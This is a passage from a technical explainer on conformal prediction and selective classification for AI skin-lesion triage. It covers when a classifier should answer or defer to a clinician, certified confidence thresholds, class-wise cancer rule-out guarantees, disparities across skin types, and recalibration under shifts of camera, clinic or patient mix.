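Once a lesion has a prediction set, another rule decides whether the program answers or a clinician looks at the lesion. The most common rule, which is easy to explain, is to answer when the set contains only one diagnosis and defer every other case. The coverage guarantee applies to all the sets together, so 90% of them can contain the recorded diagnosis even if all the one-diagnosis sets are wrong.

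### Why 90% coverage does not mean 90% right answers

Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two possible labels, such as benign and malignant. Both programs below reach 90% coverage on 100 lesions.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Right singletons | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong singletons | 10 | 10 |
| Sets with both labels | 10 | 90 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Answer rate | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 89% | 0% |

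A set with both labels always contains the right one, so it counts towards coverage even though it gives the clinician no diagnostic information. Program B gets all its coverage from such sets. Real classifiers rarely perform this badly, but the coverage guarantee does not rule it out.

There is one general limit. A wrong singleton is a set that misses the recorded diagnosis, and at most a share α of all sets miss it. Wrong singletons therefore make up at most α of all cases, which gives

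$$\text{selective error}=\frac{P(\text{wrong singleton})}{P(\text{singleton})}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{singleton})}$$

At α = 10%, the selective error is at most 11% if 90% of sets are singletons, 20% if half are, and 100% if only 10% are, as with Program B. Coverage alone cannot give a tighter limit, because every set that misses the true diagnosis could be a singleton. On Fitzpatrick17k, where sets averaged 27 diagnoses in one experiment, the limit is probably very loose.

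Lowering α also makes the prediction sets larger, which limits how much it helps. If half the sets are singletons, α has to be 2.5% to keep the error among them under 5%. But at that level, the share of singletons may fall below half.

With two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the exact error. An empty set always misses and a set with both labels never does, so all the remaining misses are wrong singletons:

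$$\text{selective error}=\frac{\alpha-P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{singleton})}$$

Suppose α is 10% and 1,000 new lesions give 500 singletons and 40 empty sets. About 100 sets will omit the true diagnosis. The 40 empty sets are among them, so about 60 of the 500 singletons are wrong, or 12%. The developer can make this estimate by counting the sets, without knowing the new lesions' diagnoses.

The formula is exact only for a version of conformal prediction that is given the true label of each case before the next one arrives. A clinic that calibrates once has a fixed miss rate that may differ from α. With 500 calibration images, that rate could easily be 13%, which would raise the error in the example to 18%. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, sets that list two or more can also miss the true one, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

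Making singletons more common lowers the general limit. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a nonconformity score that increases the share of singletons, with overall coverage as the only constraint. At α = 10%, raising that share from 40% to 60% would reduce the limit from 25% to 17%. The actual error among singletons could still rise, since the extra ones are likely to come from harder cases.

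With two labels and the simple score (1 minus the probability), the singleton rule is a confidence threshold. If the conformal threshold is 0.80, the more probable label always enters the set, and the other enters if its probability is at least 0.20. The set is therefore a singleton exactly when the top probability is above 0.80. Calibration sets this cut-off to reach a coverage target, without measuring the errors among the cases the model answers.

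The rule can still work well in practice. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to prostate biopsies, using a network that separates cancer from benign tissue. On 794 biopsies from the laboratory that supplied the training slides, the network alone made 14 errors. With prediction sets at a 99.9% target, the system gave 618 correct single answers, flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist and made one error. On 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 80% of these biopsies.

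The standard conformal procedure did not guarantee these good results, because a 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration cases and the study had 837. A plain confidence threshold that also deferred 22% of cases might have removed as many errors. Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study as an example of what they consider incorrect use of conformal prediction.

### What happened on HAM10000

Mehrtens and colleagues tested the singleton rule's assumptions by training five 34-layer networks on HAM10000, a dermoscopic image collection with seven diagnoses. The networks' average accuracy was 77.8%. For each network, the researchers drew 500 calibration images ten times, built APS sets for a range of coverage targets and averaged the results. Overall coverage was close to the target in every case.

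Coverage was much less even across set sizes. Sets containing a single diagnosis exceeded the coverage target, so a system that answered only those cases would have been more accurate than the network alone. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, which was already a good guide to its errors before the conformal step. A clinic can use that confidence directly and choose the cut-off for the error rate it wants.

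The low coverage for melanoma in this experiment is more worrying for deferral. Some melanomas may have received prediction sets containing only "mole", and under the singleton rule, those patients would be told that their lesion was harmless.

Mehrtens and colleagues then merged the seven diagnoses into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. As the coverage target rose, singletons became rarer and most sets contained both benign and malignant diagnoses, which does not help in deciding whether to take a biopsy.

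The number of diagnoses in a set is a poor basis for deferring a case. The set for the spot on the cheek contains two carcinomas, and both call for much the same next step. A set with a mole and a melanoma is the same size, but the two call for different next steps. It makes sense to work out which action each diagnosis in a set calls for before deciding whether the case is uncertain.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for a system that answers some cases and defers the rest, with a guarantee on the error rate among the cases it answers.

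### Certifying a confidence threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates give a procedure for this, which needs a classifier and labelled calibration images:

1. Choose a target for the selective error, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance δ that the procedure fails, also 5% here. List the candidate confidence thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.
2. Start with the highest threshold. Count the calibration cases that the system would answer (*m*) and the wrong answers among them (*k*).
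3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective error. This is the highest error rate at which *k* or fewer wrong answers out of *m* would still happen with probability δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than the target, the threshold passes, and the next lower one gets the same test. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound in step 3 is the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*) distribution.

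Suppose the system diagnoses 300 calibration lesions itself and gets 6 wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 3.9%, the system would make 6 or fewer errors in 300 lesions only about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3.9%, so the threshold meets a 5% target but not a 3% one.

More data slowly narrows the gap between the observed error and the bound. If the observed error stays at 2%, the bound drops below 3% at around 1,000 answered lesions. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 answered lesions with no mistakes.

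Testing several thresholds raises the chance of passing one that is too lenient. Each test has up to a 5% chance of this mistake, and a developer who tests 20 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes has 20 chances to make it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test runs at 0.25%, and the upper bound on the error rate for 6 errors in 300 rises from 3.9% to 5.5%.

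Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, as in step 4, avoids this penalty. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails its test, so it can accept a threshold whose true error is above the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes. That threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

The invented figures below, for 1,000 calibration lesions and a 5% target, show how much the order helps.

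| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Bound, tested in order | Bound, Bonferroni for four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.85 | 420 | 12 | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 520 | 20 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

When the thresholds are tested in order from highest to lowest, the last one to pass is 0.85, and the system answers 42% of lesions. With the Bonferroni correction, the lowest threshold that passes is 0.90, and the system answers 30%. A threshold of 0.80 does not pass, but its observed error is also under 5%, so a developer who looked only at observed error would have chosen it.

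The system answers the fewest cases at the highest threshold, so a procedure that starts there can stop immediately. With fewer than 59 answers, even a perfect record cannot pass a 5% target. In an ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues ignored thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. A developer could also use the validation images, which are separate from the calibration images, to pick a starting point.

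When no threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies thresholds for image classifiers, returns "not certified", answers no cases and reports the error as undefined. This is a good convention, because reporting an error of 0% would be misleading for a system that answers nothing.

Mehrtens and colleagues tried Angelopoulos and Bates's procedure on HAM10000 with 500 calibration images. The accuracy it could guarantee dropped once the system deferred so many images that it answered few. On tissue slides, their networks were already right 97.6% of the time. With 1,000 calibration images, the guaranteed accuracy stopped rising at a deferral rate of about 40%, while 10,000 images allowed higher guarantees.

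The guarantee here is that, with 95% probability, the threshold the clinic will use has a true selective error within the target. Other methods limit the error only on average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares the two approaches on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and finds that limiting the average error is less conservative. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) considers guarantees for the particular calibration set more relevant in practice. Since a clinic calibrates only once, the stronger guarantee seems worth some extra deferrals.

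Confidence thresholds don't account for diseases missing from the classifier's list, such as the keratoses that Young and colleagues' network called melanoma. *Learn then Test* can calibrate a second threshold on a separate measure of how unfamiliar an image looks. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They allowed the system to reject at most 5% of familiar images and required 99% coverage on the rest. It rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection. A skin system is unlikely to match that figure, because an unlisted skin disease would look much more like the training images than those did.

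### Clearing a lesion only when no cancer is in its set

A certified threshold limits all errors together. The 12 wrong answers at the 0.85 threshold could be 12 harmless growths given the wrong names or 12 missed melanomas. Doctors often need to rule out the dangerous possibilities in particular. Lu and colleagues give the example of suspected stroke, where doctors use a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug.

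A deferral rule can use class-wise prediction sets, which have a separate threshold for each diagnosis. The program clears a lesion as benign only if its set contains at least one diagnosis and no malignant ones. Every other lesion goes to a clinician, including any with an empty set.

The guarantee follows directly. If the program clears a melanoma, melanoma was not in the set. Class-wise calibration allows that for at most a share α of melanomas, so

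$$P(\text{cleared}\mid\text{melanoma})\;\le\;P(\text{melanoma not in the set}\mid\text{melanoma})\;\le\;\alpha$$

The same holds for every other cancer on the list. It also holds for all listed cancers together, whatever their proportions, because an average of rates that are each at most α cannot exceed α. Confusing one carcinoma with another does not break this bound as long as some malignant diagnosis stays in the set.

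An α of 10% would be far too high for melanoma. At α = 2%, a finite threshold requires at least 49 calibration cases of each cancer. With 49, the threshold is the highest of the 49 scores, and the 2% limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. About 37% of such sets would leave the true share of melanomas wrongly cleared above 2%, and 8% would leave it above 5%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the share is at most 2% needs 149 melanomas in the calibration set.

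Collecting that many cases from consecutive patients is slow. If 2% of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, finding 49 takes about 2,450 consecutive lesions, and rarer cancers take longer. If even one listed cancer has fewer than 49 cases, its threshold is infinite, so that cancer appears in every set and the program can never clear a lesion. The developer can pool rare cancers into one class, but the guarantee then applies only to the combined class as a whole.

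The drawback of the rule is that it clears fewer harmless lesions. In the class-wise example from the previous section, the threshold for melanoma was 0.98, so any lesion with a melanoma probability of 2% or more has melanoma in its set. An ordinary mole that the classifier identifies as a mole with 95% probability would still go to a clinician if its melanoma probability were 3%. A classifier that separates moles from melanomas poorly will clear almost no lesions.

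### The share of cleared lesions that are cancers

The rule limits the share of cancers that the program clears. A patient who has received an all-clear cares more about the share of cleared lesions that are cancers, which also depends on how common cancer is and how many harmless lesions the program clears. The three invented clinics below each see 1,000 lesions, and in each the program clears exactly 2% of cancers.

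| | General practice, good classifier | Cancer referral clinic, same classifier | General practice, weak classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Cancers cleared | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless lesions cleared | 600 of 950 | 442 of 700 | 48 of 950 |
| All lesions cleared | 601 | 448 | 49 |
| Cancers among cleared lesions | 0.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

At the referral clinic, the same classifier with the same guarantee leaves eight times as much cancer among the lesions it clears. The weak classifier also satisfies the guarantee, but it leaves clinicians with only 49 fewer lesions to review, and the share of cancers among the lesions it clears is about 12 times as high as with the good classifier. A developer should report both rates, along with the share of lesions that the program clears.

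*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these numbers can diverge among 123 patients with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. A model estimated each patient's two-year risk of death, and a prediction set turned the estimate into one of three actions. Patients whose set contained only "survives" went without review. A set containing only "dies" raised an urgent flag, and any other set led to an ordinary review. Li and colleagues count flags as review because flagged patients also take up a doctor's time.

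They compared several rules at a 90% coverage target, averaging over 200 random splits of the patients:

| Rule | Patients reviewed | Deaths released without review | Deaths among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 100% | 0% | none released |
| One threshold, after adjusting the risk scores to the local death rate | 43% | 39% | 15% |
| A separate threshold for each outcome | 96% | 2% | 8% |

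The adjustment cut the workload by more than half, and overall coverage only fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. A single threshold is determined mostly by the patients who survived, so overall coverage can be high even when the deaths are not covered.

Separate thresholds avoided most of these errors, mainly by sending nearly everyone to review. Each calibration set had only 31 patients and about seven deaths, too few for a finite threshold for death at this target, which requires at least nine. Larger calibration sets helped somewhat, but with 61 patients the system still reviewed 85% of cases and released about 7% of the patients who died. The study is small and its percentages would not carry over to skin lesions, but melanoma is also rare, so the same shortage of cases will arise there.

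### When mistakes have different costs

Chow's rule, which answers when the top probability is high enough, treats every wrong answer as equally bad. The extension to unequal costs is simple. Let *p* be the total probability of all malignant diagnoses. Suppose a missed cancer has a cost of 100, an unnecessary biopsy 5, and a referral to a clinician 1. The expected costs of the three possible actions are then

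$$\text{clear: } 100\,p \qquad \text{biopsy: } 5\,(1-p) \qquad \text{defer: } 1$$

The program chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. It clears a lesion when the probability of malignancy, *p*, is below 1%, recommends a biopsy when *p* is above 80%, and defers everything in between to a clinician. For the spot on the cheek, *p* is 0.78, so the expected loss is 78 for clearing it, 1.1 for a biopsy and 1 for deferral. The program therefore defers it, by a narrow margin. A threshold on the probability of the top diagnosis, which is 0.51, would also defer this lesion, but it would not reflect how close the case is to a biopsy recommendation.

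*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, by Casacuberta and Kanade, studies a more general version in which the cost of abstaining can depend on the true label. This suits skin cancer because a referral delays treatment. If deferring a cancer costs 3 instead of 1, deferral costs 1 + 2*p* on average. The program then defers only when the probability of cancer is between about 1% and 57%, a narrower range than before, so the spot on the cheek now goes straight to biopsy. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that the cases to defer form one unbroken range of probabilities, whatever the costs. With a suitably calibrated classifier, a developer can change the costs later without retraining.

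For telling benign lesions from malignant ones, it also seems to help to train the network to answer every case, then use expected costs to decide when it should abstain.

The cut-off for clearing a lesion is the rule's weak point, because it depends on the classifier distinguishing a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and the earlier evidence on overconfident networks gives reason to doubt that it can. If 3% of the lesions with a stated risk just under 1% were cancers, the expected cost of clearing them would be three times that of deferring them. It is safer to use the costs to choose α for each cancer, then enforce it with the class-wise rule and calibration cases. The cost of a referral also depends on how often the clinician is right, which this calculation treats as fixed.

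Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, combine the two ideas. Their method penalizes harm when choosing prediction sets and actions, then tests the resulting policy on separate calibration data, correcting for testing several claims. Their motivating example is a melanoma that a system sends to routine follow-up. They evaluated the method on several image collections, including dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019. On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, its severe error rate was 0.54%, compared with 4.68% for a method without a harm penalty.

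### Guarantees for the cases the system selects

A clinic may prefer to directly limit the share of cleared lesions that are cancers. Conformal selection does this for a batch of cases. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) describes a general method that could be applied to skin lesions. For example, suppose a clinic receives 200 lesions in a day, has 999 calibration lesions with known outcomes, and wants at most 2% of the lesions it clears to be cancers.

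1. For each new lesion, count the calibration cancers that looked at least as benign to the classifier. Add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the lesion's conformal p-value, and a small one means that few cancers look so harmless.
2. Sort the 200 p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest number *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.02 × *k*/200, and clear those *k* lesions. This step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries.

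Clearing 120 lesions requires the 120th p-value to be at most 0.012, so at most 11 calibration cancers can look as benign as the least benign-looking lesion in the group. Cancers that look this benign make up about 1.2% of all calibration lesions, and 60% of the day's lesions look this benign. Since 1.2% is a fiftieth of 60%, about 2% of the cleared lesions should be cancers.

The 2% is an average over many days, so the share on a single day can be higher. Conformal selection also requires the calibration lesions to contain cancers in the same proportion as the clinic's patients, so it is a poor match for a calibration set to which the developer has deliberately added cancers. The class-wise rule doesn't need this, because it calibrates each type of cancer separately.

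*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends selection from right-or-wrong outcomes to losses of different sizes, with examples from drug discovery and predicting health outcomes. In dermatology, a missed melanoma could then count as a larger loss than a missed basal cell carcinoma, which is usually less dangerous.

Selection also affects the sets a clinician sees, because 90% coverage over all patients does not guarantee 90% among the patients the system selects. Coverage fails for singletons for the same reason. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) builds prediction sets whose coverage holds for the selected cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) jointly sets one threshold for accepting cases and another for the length of their sets, aiming for the shortest sets that meet targets for both the answer rate and the error. Either would suit a system that shows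 short sets for the cases it accepts and sends the rest to a specialist without a set.

### How deferral can widen the gap between groups

Deferral usually raises average accuracy, but most of the gain may go to patients for whom the classifier already worked well. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. They used ordinary confidence thresholds, and none of the datasets contained skin lesions.

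The X-ray experiment is the closest to a clinic. The network had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Many training images of the condition therefore showed a tube or another device, and the network learned to rely on these devices. It did worst on patients with fluid but no device, who may not have been treated yet. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved, but accuracy for this group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. When the network had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately fell as it abstained more.

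Even when accuracy rose in every group, it rose by unequal amounts. In a task about pairs of sentences, Jones and colleagues raised the threshold until the network classified only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

A threshold removes the network's least confident answers. This helps in a group where most answers are right, because the mistakes tend to have low confidence, but not in a group where most answers are wrong, because the confident answers are mainly mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, deferral steadily improves accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and steadily reduces it in one that starts below. Many of the skin classifiers described so far, including those with 114 diagnoses on Fitzpatrick17k, start well below 50%. The proof is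 for two-way decisions, however, so it may not carry over exactly to these classifiers.

An invented example shows how an average could hide this in a skin clinic:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error when answering all | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Answered with a threshold | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Wrong among them | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Answer rate | 75% | 40% | 68% |
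| Selective error | 2% | 25% | 4.7% |

After the clinic introduces deferral, overall error falls from 14% to 4.7%, but error for patients with darker skin falls only from 30% to 25%. Before deferral, these patients were three times as likely as other patients to get a wrong answer, and now they are more than 12 times as likely. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for certified thresholds, where a single threshold can satisfy the overall error limit while a minority group exceeds it.

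Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining their networks with group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. The groups then had similar accuracy before any deferral, and deferral improved all of them at similar rates, though small gaps remained in two collections. The method needs group labels during training, and skin type labels are often wrong.

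A developer could also set a separate confidence threshold for each skin type, but each threshold needs its own certification, which is difficult with few images. Fitzpatrick17k has about 640 images of type VI skin, so a 15% calibration share contains about 96. If the system answers half of them, it gives 48 answers, but certifying a 5% error target takes at least 59, all correct. For 95% confidence in the results for all six skin types together, the minimum rises to 94 error-free answers per type.

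Any report on a deferral system should give the answer rate and the selective error for each skin type, with the number of cases behind each figure and an upper bound on the error. It should also break down cancers by skin type and give the share that the program wrongly clears. The answer rate is needed because deferring nearly every patient with dark skin can hide poor performance on them. Li and Yu's method makes no claim about a subgroup unless the data support it. The equivalent for a skin type with too few cases is to mark the error "not certified" and defer all of those patients until more cases are available. They would lose the faster answer that others get, which is a disadvantage where appointments are scarce, but the clinic would not be giving them automatic answers of unknown accuracy.

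## Keeping the guarantee when patients, cameras or clinics change

A threshold set in one clinic keeps its 90% coverage only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. In dermatology, exchangeability can fail in three ways.

The images may change, for example when a clinic replaces its dermatoscopes with smartphones. This is called covariate shift if a given image still implies the same probability of each diagnosis. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a change in the demographic mix as an example. Diseases may also become more or less common, for example when a system moves from general practice to a cancer clinic. This is label shift if each disease still looks the same. Some patients may also have a disease that is not on the classifier's list. Their prediction sets never contain the correct diagnosis, because a set can include only listed diagnoses.

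In practice, a change of clinic or camera usually mixes these problems. Switching from a dermatoscope to a phone fits neither definition neatly, because the same mole looks different in the two images and the calibration set may contain nothing like a phone photograph.

### From dermoscopic images to phone photographs

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, tested a classifier on images from a different type of camera. The classifier used an image and the patient's age, sex and lesion site to choose among basal cell carcinoma, melanoma, mole and benign keratosis. They developed it on 11,259 images from HAM10000 and Derm7pt, another collection with dermoscopic images. They used 60% of the images for training and a separate 10% each for choosing the model, calibrating it, setting the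 deferral thresholds and testing. They then applied the system, unchanged, to 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection.

Basal cell carcinoma made up 61% of images there, up from 5%, while moles fell from 70% to 18% and melanoma from 14% to 4%. The prediction sets had a separate threshold for each diagnosis and a 90% coverage target. The results below are averages over five training runs.

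| | Original sources | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering every case | 82.3% | 66.0% |
| Coverage | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Average set size | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Share of singletons | 51.0% | 26.4% |
| Melanomas classified as melanoma | 66.7% | 41.2% |

On the smartphone photographs, the classifier called 43% of the melanomas moles, although there were only 52 melanomas to test.

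Changed disease frequencies alone should not have lowered coverage. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) explain that class-wise thresholds remain valid however the frequencies change, because the guarantee holds for each disease separately. Chance may explain part of the drop, since each calibration set had at most about 60 basal cell carcinomas and coverage on the phone photographs had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the five runs.

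Differences in the images also seem to reduce the classifier's accuracy. Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from both sources, so that the diagnosis frequencies matched. Their main accuracy measure, macro-F1, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, still fell by 14.8 points, about three quarters of the 19.4-point drop on the full data.

Performance can drop this much even without a switch to smartphone images. In *NeuroPlast*, a network trained on HAM10000 classified dermoscopic images from a Barcelona collection. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

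### Why deferral got worse too

Ideally, a classifier would defer more cases on unfamiliar data and stay accurate on the rest. Shakir and colleagues compared four deferral rules, all set on data from the original sources. One answers when the prediction set contains a single diagnosis, one when the top probability is high enough, and one when the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities is low. The fourth adds up four warning signs: low confidence, high entropy, a large set, and a high "energy" score computed from the logits.

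The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, show how many times more often each rule answered when the classifier was right than when it was wrong.

| Rule | Answer rate, original | Answer rate, phone | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, phone | Right-to-wrong ratio, original | Right-to-wrong ratio, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 51.0% | 26.4% | 89.9% | 65.2% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
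| Confidence | 35.1% | 7.4% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 11 | 3.1 |
| Entropy | 35.2% | 7.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 10 | 3.4 |
| Combined | 32.4% | 11.5% | 97.9% | 93.0% | 9.9 | 6.8 |

The singleton rule deferred nearly three quarters of the phone photographs, but its accuracy on the rest was 65.2%, about the same as if it had answered every case.

The confidence rule was less accurate on the phone photographs because the classifier made more mistakes and its confidence was worse at singling them out. On the original sources, the rule answered 42% of the cases the classifier had right and 4% of those it had wrong, a ratio of 11. On the phone photographs, it answered 10% and 3%. If the ratio had stayed at 11, the extra mistakes alone would have lowered the rule's accuracy from 98.1% to about 95.5%. The other 10 points of the fall came from the weaker confidence signal.

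A direct measure shows the same loss. The probability that a random wrong answer had lower confidence than a random right one fell from 0.82 to 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The equivalent figure for set size fell from 0.62 to 0.56.

Temperature scaling cut the calibration error on the phone photographs from 21.1% to 11.6%, but as in earlier experiments, better probabilities did not improve the ranking. A stricter threshold did not help much either. Moving from the loosest to the strictest version of the combined rule raised accuracy on the answered phone photographs from 87.3% to 93.8%, but cut the share answered from 34.3% to 7.6%.

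The combined rule held up best, but it left 88.5% of the photographs to specialists. It answered roughly 158 and got about 11 of them wrong. Another clinic may need a different uncertainty measure, since *Beyond Accuracy*, the benchmark on retinal disease, found none that was best across diseases and networks. Averaging a network's answers over altered copies of each image improved deferral for glaucoma with one network, but made a second network less accurate for another eye disease. Each clinic therefore has to test both the uncertainty measure and the threshold on local cases.

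Nobody knows how the move affected patients with different skin tones, because the collections had no usable skin-tone labels. Accuracy was highest for patients under 40, at 78%, but this average is misleading because 159 of their 209 images were moles and only two were melanomas. When each diagnosis counted equally, accuracy was 36%.

### Diseases missing from the list

If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease that is not on the model's list of diagnoses, coverage cannot exceed 95%. Adding such cases to the calibration data does not help these patients, because their diagnosis can never be in a prediction set. Each added case has an infinite nonconformity score, so with a 90% target the threshold rises until the sets cover about 94.7% of the other patients, which makes everyone's set larger. If more than 10% of calibration cases are unlisted, a 90% target requires an infinite threshold,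 and every set contains every listed diagnosis.

The system therefore has to recognise these patients in some other way, which is hard. Shakir and colleagues tested whether scores from one of their trained networks could distinguish 362 images from Diverse Dermatology Images, with diagnoses outside their four, from familiar cases. The AUROC was 0.50 for confidence, 0.52 for the spread of the probabilities and 0.60 for the energy score. An energy-score threshold that caught 95% of the unlisted cases would also have flagged 97% of the familiar ones. The scores did this poorly even though the unlisted images were also clinic photographs from a different hospital, which should have made them easier to spot.

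Extending the list, or adding an "other" category, helps with diseases for which the developer has images. For the rest, a clinic can at least measure how common they are by recording every diagnosis not on the list. The 84.2% coverage above excludes patients with unlisted diseases. A patient with squamous cell carcinoma, for example, would have counted as a miss if included.

### Recalibrating on local cases

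The most dependable way to restore the guarantee is to compute new thresholds from labelled cases at the new clinic. This works even if no one knows what has changed, as long as those cases resemble the ones the clinic will see in future.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from two others, where coverage fell below target. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images brought coverage back to target. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from an outside collection gave 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, against a target of 90%.

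Recalibration does not improve the classifier. If the Brazilian clinic had recalibrated, the prediction sets would have reached 90% coverage by getting larger, and confidence would still have been poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The deferral threshold also needs to be certified locally, and because confidence is such a weak signal there, the classifier might be allowed to answer very few cases. Mehrtens and colleagues say it is debatable whether a large set of new labels would be better used to improve the classifier. A sensible compromise is to retrain on most of the labels and keep the rest for calibration.

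Collecting 1,000 diagnoses in every clinic is a lot of work. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled local images, using the classifier's own predictions in place of diagnoses. Their guarantee weakens as the shift grows and as the classifier gets worse, and the prediction sets get larger. They tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects. The method looks risky for melanoma, since a classifier that labels melanomas as moles would be calibrated on those errors.

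### Reweighting the calibration cases

When the mix of patients changes in a known way, a clinic may be able to keep its old calibration images and give some of them more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by how much more common such cases are in the new setting:

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among new cases}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among calibration cases}}$$

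The threshold is then the score at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest score to the highest, reaches 90% of the total weight. The total weight includes the new patient's own weight, which is assigned a score of infinity.

The 19 calibration scores used earlier gave a threshold of 0.80. Suppose that five of them (0.46, 0.59, 0.73, 0.80 and 0.93) come from patients with dark skin, and that the system moves to a clinic where such patients are about half of the total. These five scores then need three times the weight of the others. The calibration weights add up to 14 + 15 = 29, and a new patient with dark skin adds 3, bringing the total to 32. The scores up to 0.80 have a combined weight of 26, or 81% of the total, which is too little. Adding 0.93 brings it to 91%, so the threshold rises to 0.93. A diagnosis now needs a probability of only 0.07 to enter the set, so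 seborrheic keratosis is added for the spot on the cheek.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases at a 90% target. Weighting with the true frequencies raised coverage to 90.8%, and estimated weights gave 91.0%. They estimated the weights by training a second classifier to tell new cases from calibration cases and using its odds, which takes only unlabelled data.

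The wing data had five measurements per case, whereas a photograph has many thousands of pixels. If a second classifier can always tell a phone photograph from a dermoscopic image, the new photograph's weight is enormous compared with the calibration weights, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every diagnosis. Reweighting therefore cannot correct for a change of camera. It suits changes in simple patient characteristics, such as age or skin type. A clinic may be able to use it while keeping a sensitive characteristic of each patient private. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares its patients' other data but gives only the overall proportion with the sensitive characteristic. That proportion is enough to compute the weights if patients in each group are otherwise alike in both places.

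Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common estimate of its effective size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If a calibration set has 900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and a new clinic sees both groups equally often, weighting the images to match the clinic reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 360. The loss is even larger under some guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group has a weight of 21 and everyone else a weight of about 1. A bound based on the largest weight effectively divides the size of the whole calibration set by 21.

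When disease frequency changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same idea with one weight per diagnosis. The new clinic's frequencies can come from its past records or from unlabelled images. Suppose a classifier has always flagged 80% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions, and it flags 38% of all lesions at the new clinic. If the share of cancers is *q*, then 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.38, so *q* is 40%.

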